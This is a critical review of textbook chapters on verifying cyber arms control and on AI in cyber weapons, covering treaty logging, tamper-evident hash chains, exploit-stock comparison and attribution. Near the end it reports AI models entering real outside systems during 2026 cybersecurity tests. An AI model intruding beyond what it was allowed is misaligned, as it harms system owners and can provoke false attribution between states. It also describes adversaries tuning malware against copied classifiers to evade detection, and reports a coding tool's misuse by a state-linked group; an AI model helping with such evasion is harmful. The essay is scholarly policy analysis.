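The authors cite data retention laws, including a 2006 EU directive, as a precedent for such logging. They do not mention that the European Court of Justice declared the directive invalid in 2014 because it interfered too much with privacy. A treaty limited to military networks would raise fewer privacy objections.

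An anonymisation service such as Tor passes a connection through several relays so that the recipient cannot see where it came from. A log at the sender's end can still show a connection to a Tor relay. Tor disguises its traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic, but Reinhold and Reuter cite a 2010 study that found statistical differences between the two. Detection would show only that somebody had used Tor, which is not itself an attack. A treaty could prohibit anonymisation services on the monitored networks, but intelligence agencies also use them for work that the treaty might allow.

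Looking for exploits is more direct. Public databases list known flaws, and inspectors could search the content of traffic for the patterns that exploits of these flaws produce. This partly avoids the dual-use problem, because inspectors can consider where the traffic comes from and where it is going. Security testers attack systems whose owners have agreed to it, so an exploit sent from a military network to a foreign power company would need an explanation. The second edition adds that attackers can encode exploits so that common detection methods miss them.

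This method misses zero-day exploits because inspectors do not know what pattern to search for. The chapter cites a 2017 study by RAND, a US research institute, which found that such flaws last 6.9 years on average between private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter last at most about a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. In one year, outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile. The data, reported in Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), covered more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, of which 40 percent were still secret.

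These figures are uncertain. Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, call public research on the subject sparse. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a man whose company sells exploits puts the average life closer to one year. In another report, RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost between 125 and 375 million dollars. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the flaws will last.

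Reinhold and Reuter suggest that inspectors can store logs and search them again once a flaw has become public. But metadata do not contain the exploit, so inspectors would have to store the content of the traffic, perhaps for years, and few armed forces would agree to that.

The authors also argue that most attackers use known flaws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* supports this even for experienced military cyber commands. But those commands are not working under a treaty whose inspectors look for known exploits. A state that wanted to cheat on such a treaty would have a good reason to use its zero-day exploits instead.

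### Can anyone trust the logs?

All this depends on logs that the monitored state cannot secretly rewrite. The authors suggest chaining the entries with hashes. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and it changes if the data change.

In a log with three entries, for example, the first hash covers entry 1, the second covers entry 2 and the first hash, and the third covers entry 3 and the second hash. If an official later deletes a connection from entry 1, none of the three hashes will match the log. An inspector who already has a copy of the third hash will notice the change. Without such a copy outside the state's control, the official could hide the deletion by recalculating all three hashes. An inspector also can't use the hashes to detect that entry 1 was false from the start, because they would all match.

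The proposal also includes storing a hash of the logging program in the chain, so that inspectors can see whether anyone has changed the program. The hash does not prove that all traffic passes through it.

Earlier in the chapter, Reinhold and Reuter write that digital data produce no reliable traces for monitoring an institution, which is hard to reconcile with a proposal that relies on logged traffic. In the first edition, they even described attackers' tracks as visible by default, but they later cut this remark.

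Agreeing in advance on which logs to keep resolves much of this contradiction. After an ordinary attack, investigators start with the victim and work back through hijacked machines to an unknown attacker. Treaty inspectors would start at a known military network and examine the traffic leaving it. The logs are reliable evidence as long as they cover every connection out of the network, but they would not record the activity of an officer who works from a rented server or a café.

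The chapters also return to the idea that people can redesign cyberspace. Bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force decide how networks function and could build in more transparency. The sea and outer space can't be redesigned in this way, but the chapters hardly use this difference. The proposed measures deliberately leave existing systems as they are, because states will accept such measures more easily.

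They acknowledge that some of the measurements are very general and that researchers still have to find out how much these would show. They also see a need for a way to update thresholds as technology changes. They leave open how to stop states from circumventing or manipulating the monitoring, which is the most serious gap, since the checks are meant to catch states that cheat. In 2019 they had added that the proposals would soon need an evaluation. The second edition omits that sentence and does not mention two systems that Reinhold had helped to design in the meantime.

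### Comparing secret stocks of exploits

One of these systems is ExTRUST, which Reinhold and four colleagues published in 2023. It is based on the idea that a zero-day exploit loses value if a rival has it too, because the rival has probably protected its own systems. Both states could then disclose the flaw without losing much, and everybody would be safer. But neither will show the other its list of exploits to find out which ones they share.

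ExTRUST compares the lists without revealing them. Each state describes a flaw by the affected product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function in the code, then turns the description into a hash. In a first prototype, the states put these hashes into a shared database. This was unsafe because a state could hash many possible descriptions and see which matched.

The designers therefore switched to multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a joint result without revealing their data to each other. Each state learns which of its own flaws at least one other state also holds, but not which state that is. If only two states take part, each knows that the other holds any shared flaw.

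To estimate the running time, the designers ran a random calculation of similar size on five servers. Five states with up to 500 flaws each would need about half an hour, and 15 states with 1,000 flaws each would need about eight hours, which is fast enough for diplomacy. The designers had required that a state be able to run a comparison without the others, but the system does not allow this. They accept the limitation because it also prevents states from testing guesses in private.

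The more the stocks overlap, the more exploits ExTRUST would retire. The overlap may be larger than RAND's 5.7 percent suggests. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws become public, which is not the same as how often rival services find them in secret. ExTRUST will also miss a match if two experts describe the same flaw differently, and Reinhold leaves the question of whether they would to future research.

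ExTRUST also cannot show whether a state has entered its best exploits, or whether an entry is a real exploit or a guess meant to probe other states' stocks. A state that finds a match does not have to disclose the flaw. ExTRUST could therefore help states that already want to reduce their stocks, but it cannot verify that they have done so.

### Showing that a state was not involved

The other system, which Reinhold designed with Reuter, is meant to prevent a state from retaliating against the wrong country. Suppose state B discovers an attack that came from a computer in neutral state D, and suspects its rival A. If A has been logging metadata wherever its military and intelligence networks connect to the outside, it can hand over the logs for the period of the attack. B then searches them for connections to its own systems or to the computer in D that match the attack in time and volume.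 If it finds none, it has less reason to retaliate against A.

This is more practical than general monitoring, because B knows what to look for and nobody has to decide what counts as a cyber weapon. A also keeps control of its logs until it chooses to release them. But A may hesitate to release them, because they could expose an operation against a third state.

Reinhold suggests that states could base how long they keep the logs on how long attacks usually go unnoticed. He cites Mandiant's estimates that the worldwide average fell from 146 days in 2016 to 56 days in 2019. But Mandiant also found that the group in Shanghai kept its access to victims for 356 days on average, and in one case for almost five years. A log that goes back only a few months would miss the beginning of such an operation.

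A guilty state could also leave connections out of its log. B would notice if its own records showed a connection missing from A's. But if A had attacked through D, B's records would show only D, and B would need D's help to discover the omission. A could also have nominally private hackers carry out the attack, since the scheme does not cover their networks. Reinhold does not want to extend the logging to civilian networks, because that would amount to mass surveillance.

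He concedes that B will believe the logs only if A is credible in other ways. This severely limits a scheme intended for rivals who distrust each other. As a next step, he suggests that neutral inspectors inspect the gateways on site, as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. They could check whether the logs are complete, but only if intelligence services let outsiders into some of their most secret facilities.

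## What artificial intelligence changes about cyber weapons and their control

Inspectors who logged every connection out of a military network would collect far more data than they could read. Armed forces that defend networks already have this problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) expect both groups to turn to artificial intelligence (AI), by which they mostly mean machine learning. A machine learning program works out its own rules from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

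The chapter is new in the second edition, but Reinhold and Reuter had already published it almost word for word in 2022. That version, *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, which Reinhold edited with Niklas Schörnig. For the textbook, they added learning objectives, exercises, cross-references and a footnote on biased training data. They cite nothing later than 2020 in the text, so the chapter does not cover today's chatbots and coding agents.

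### Why AI suits cyber weapons

Reinhold and Reuter call AI and cyber tools "natural siblings". Both are software, and building them takes similar skills. Cyber tools are often modular, so their makers can swap parts when a target updates its systems. Flame, a spying program found in the Middle East in 2012, had many different modules, and an AI component could be another. Programmers can also simulate a target network in every detail and train a system on it, which is cheaper than testing a physical weapon. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that programs can generate useful training data by playing against themselves.

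The other reason is time pressure. As more machines go online, defenders have to watch more devices and search more data, but still react almost at once. Reinhold and Reuter therefore expect militaries to let software make some decisions, or at least choose what operators see. Eventually, automated defences might respond to automated attacks with no human involved. Reinhold and Reuter also expect other states to copy the 2018 US strategy of "defend forward", under which American forces work constantly inside adversaries' networks to get early warning of attacks and keep foreign hackers busy.

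This argument is stronger for defence than for attack. A defender may have seconds to respond, while an attacker can often prepare for months, as with the satellite attack at the start of the war in Ukraine. But the difference disappears if a defensive system strikes back automatically, since it then attacks someone else's computers under the same time pressure.

### Decisions at machine speed

A machine-learning system often gives an answer without reasons that a human can follow. An operator who has to act on its warning within seconds cannot check it and may approve whatever the system recommends. The operator has probably never seen the training data either, and so cannot judge whether the system has learned from comparable situations. The operator may therefore add nothing to the decision, despite being formally in charge.

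Researchers in explainable AI are trying to make such decisions understandable, while the system is making them or afterwards. Reinhold and Reuter doubt that explanations during the decision can help here, because the operator does not have time to read them. In 2022 they described the whole field as theoretical concepts without general applicability, and they kept that description in 2024.

Reinhold and Reuter also worry about crises between states. Suppose state A's defensive system disables a server in state B because it mistakes the server for the source of an attack. B demands an explanation. A's officials can use the emergency line that the textbook recommends, but they can tell B little because they do not know why the system acted. Reinhold and Reuter consider such a crisis unlikely for now, though they point out that states are discussing the use of AI in modernising their nuclear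 arsenals.

An explanation that arrives three hours later is useless to the operator, but diplomats could still use it to prevent retaliation. A could also tell B straight away that the action was automatic and that A has switched the system off. B might not believe this, since a state that had acted deliberately would say the same.

The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that the offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear war. That seems right, because much depends on what a system may do without human approval. If A allowed its system to act only on A's own networks, the server in B would still be running. Reinhold and Reuter do not propose such a limit, but they recommend learning from the debate about autonomous weapons, which has dealt with the same questions of human control for longer.

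### Automated attribution

A program that names the likely culprit of an attack can be wrong because its makers trained it badly, its input is biased, or the attacker has planted false traces. Reinhold and Reuter add the more serious possibility that an attacker who obtains the model and its training data can rebuild the program and privately test a planned attack on it. The attacker can then adjust the attack until the program overlooks it or blames someone else.

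The new footnote on bias gives gender and race as examples, which have little to do with malware. The textbook's table of incidents provides a better example, because intelligence and law-enforcement agencies named most of the alleged actors in it. A program trained on such cases would learn whom these agencies tend to accuse, so if its output matched their accusation about a new attack, that would not be independent evidence.

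### Models that inspectors cannot count

Trained models and their training data are files that anyone who has them can copy, and they have no fixed location. Reinhold and Reuter conclude that inspectors could not count AI systems or measure their performance against a threshold, and would have to rely on the owner's assurance that a system is civilian.

Most of this is already true of ordinary software. But an AI system's performance depends heavily on its training, so the authors ask whether states could control the trade in training data instead. In 2022 they referred readers to another chapter of the same volume for an answer, but in the textbook they dropped the reference and left the question open. Data are as easy to copy as programs, so such controls could work only for data that are secret or hard to produce.

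They do not consider hardware, which looks more promising today. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train the strongest models, and inspectors can count them. Governments treat these chips as strategic goods, and a press release distributed by idw (2025), a German science news service, describes a geopolitical race for computing capacity. But counting chips would help to control only the training of new models, because someone who steals a finished model needs far less hardware to run it.

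### Recognising code and its authors

Reinhold and Reuter also think AI could help arms control. One idea, which they call unexplored, is to track the spread of cyber weapons by looking for pieces of their code. Attackers nearly always change code before they reuse it, so a search for exact copies would probably miss the changed versions. A machine-learning system could instead estimate how closely a program resembles a known sample.

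How useful this is depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose a system checks a million files, of which 100 contain weapon code. It finds 95 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless files. That makes about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. These figures are invented, but the problem will arise wherever weapons are rare. Even a correct alarm shows only that the code is there, and a security tester may have a good reason to have it.

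The same technique could link attacks to the people behind them. Military hackers build up their tools over years and adapt them for each operation, so fragments of code and working habits tend to recur. Attackers can fake some of these signs, but the authors hope that AI will detect similarities the attackers are unaware of. They say that investigators already use such methods. One of the studies they cite for this, by Kanzig and colleagues (2019), is about detecting the channels through which intruders control infected machines, not identifying the intruders.

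Two developments make this approach less promising. In their chapter on verification, Reinhold and Reuter write that the great majority of attacks, even by presumed state actors, use off-the-shelf tools. The style of such a tool points to the person who wrote it rather than the person using it. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*, large language models can now also write malware, including code that changes itself to avoid detection. If several states use the same model to write their code, that code may show few personal habits.

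### A sealed classifier

The most ambitious proposal is a program that examines a piece of software and outputs only "weapon" or "not a weapon", because states do not want inspectors to learn how their software works. Reinhold and Reuter treat the black-box character of AI as a danger earlier in the chapter, but they think it could be an advantage here because it conceals the steps between input and output. The parties would calculate a hash of the classifier to show that nobody has tampered with it, as in the proposal for tamper-evident logs.

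But a matching hash shows only that the classifier is the one the parties agreed on. If it misclassified a certain kind of malware when they sealed it, it will keep doing so, and checking the hash won't reveal the error.

It is also unclear how the parties could agree on a classifier, because they would have to train it on examples of weapons and non-weapons, and states have no common definition of a cyber weapon. Reinhold and Reuter's 2021 classification model avoids this problem by leaving the final judgement to an official and letting each state set its own threshold. A classifier with two possible answers would need one threshold for all states, and the negotiators' dispute over definitions would become a dispute over training data.

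Making a cyber classifier opaque adds no protection for the inspected state's secrets and makes the classifier's mistakes harder to find. The secrets are protected because the inspector sees only the classifier's answer. The argument for opacity confuses the software under inspection with the program that inspects it. The authors cite work by Kütt and colleagues (2018), who wanted to let inspectors verify a nuclear warhead without seeing sensitive measurements. The computing platform they developed is open source, so everyone can study how it works, and only the measurements stay secret. A cyber classifier could be open in the same way.

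States are unlikely to trust a classifier they cannot examine, but openness would cause a different problem. A state with its own copy could test its malware in private and modify it until the classifier labelled it "not a weapon". The authors describe this trick for attribution programs but do not mention that it would work here too.

They do call their proposals "mere outlines". *Outlook*, the textbook's closing chapter, written by Reinhold and 20 others (Reuter, Aal et al., 2024), looks 5 to 15 years ahead and is even more cautious. It says that AI could make verification easier, but calls the subject "uncharted territory" and the long-term results "questionable". That is a fairer assessment of the sealed classifier than the one in the chapter that discusses it.

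### Conflicts with the rest of the book

Reinhold and Reuter write that it is presumably only a matter of time until armed forces use cyber weapons openly in a full-scale war. This prediction was reasonable when they made it, but they should have changed it by 2024. They last consulted one of their online sources in January 2022, a month before the invasion of Ukraine. In chapter 7 of the same edition, they report that the war in Ukraine was the first open military conflict accompanied by strong activity in cyberspace. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) now describes cyber operations as a regular part of modern warfare, with Ukraine and Iran as examples.

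Chapters 7 and 16 make claims about cost that seem to conflict but can both be true, though students are left to reconcile them on their own. Chapter 16 describes offensive cyber capability as relatively inexpensive, and suggests that this has helped newcomers such as North Korea and could shift the balance of power in some regions. Chapter 7 presents the FIfF campaign's argument that cyber weapons are expensive. Chapter 16 is comparing cyber weapons with conventional arms, while FIfF objects to spending large sums on keeping everybody's systems insecure. RAND's estimate for keeping a few cyber weapons working is a lot of money, but very little compared with the budget of a large air force.

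### The forecast in 2026

The authors were right that AI would become part of cyber operations. According to the Lieber Institute, the US company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an allegedly Chinese state-sponsored group had misused the company's coding tool, Claude Code. The authors also expected commercial security products to speed up military adoption of AI, and commercial AI has become even more important than they thought.

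The chapters were less successful at predicting what AI would do. They describe systems that filter data, detect anomalies and recommend responses. They do not discuss systems that find software flaws and write exploits, although DARPA, the US military's research agency, had held a contest for such programs in 2016. General-purpose commercial models can now do both. Table.Media's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that language models are getting better at finding flaws and that experts consider Europe badly prepared.

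Better tools for finding flaws help defenders as well as attackers, because developers can fix a flaw once they know about it. If AI finds the flaws that intelligence services keep secret, the services' zero-day exploits will lose value sooner.

Reinhold and Reuter did not foresee that private companies would control some of the most capable tools. Claude Code is a commercial product, and its maker's choice of whom to sell it to is a decision about proliferation. A company can make that decision alone, while the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement first have to agree on a control list.

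This gives arms control an opportunity that the chapters miss. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice misuse and block the user, whereas the seller of an exploit loses control of it as soon as the buyer has a copy. The opportunity doesn't extend to models that anyone can download, so the chapters' warning about copying applies to them in full.

The chapters also do not cover break-ins that nobody ordered. In 2026, AI models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The textbook classifies attacks by whether a government ordered them and what the attacker wanted, and these cases do not fit either criterion well. Investigators might trace such an intrusion to the right company within a day and still misunderstand it. A government that found a foreign company's model in its networks could easily suspect the company's home state, whose officials might know nothing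 about the intrusion.

Reinhold has since contributed to the *CNTR Monitor 2025*, an annual report on technology and arms control that focused on AI. idw lists him among the 16 authors without specifying his part. The report covers systems already in use or nearly ready, rather than distant scenarios of fully automated war. According to PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025* (2025), the report concludes, much as chapter 16 does, that AI can accelerate fighting and help malicious actors but could also make verification more effective by analysing large amounts of data. The examples of misuse come from biology and chemistry, however, and the press release does not mention cyber weapons. Reinhold's other publications of 2025 and 2026 on PEASEC's list are about undersea data cables and civil society's potential role in protecting critical infrastructure.
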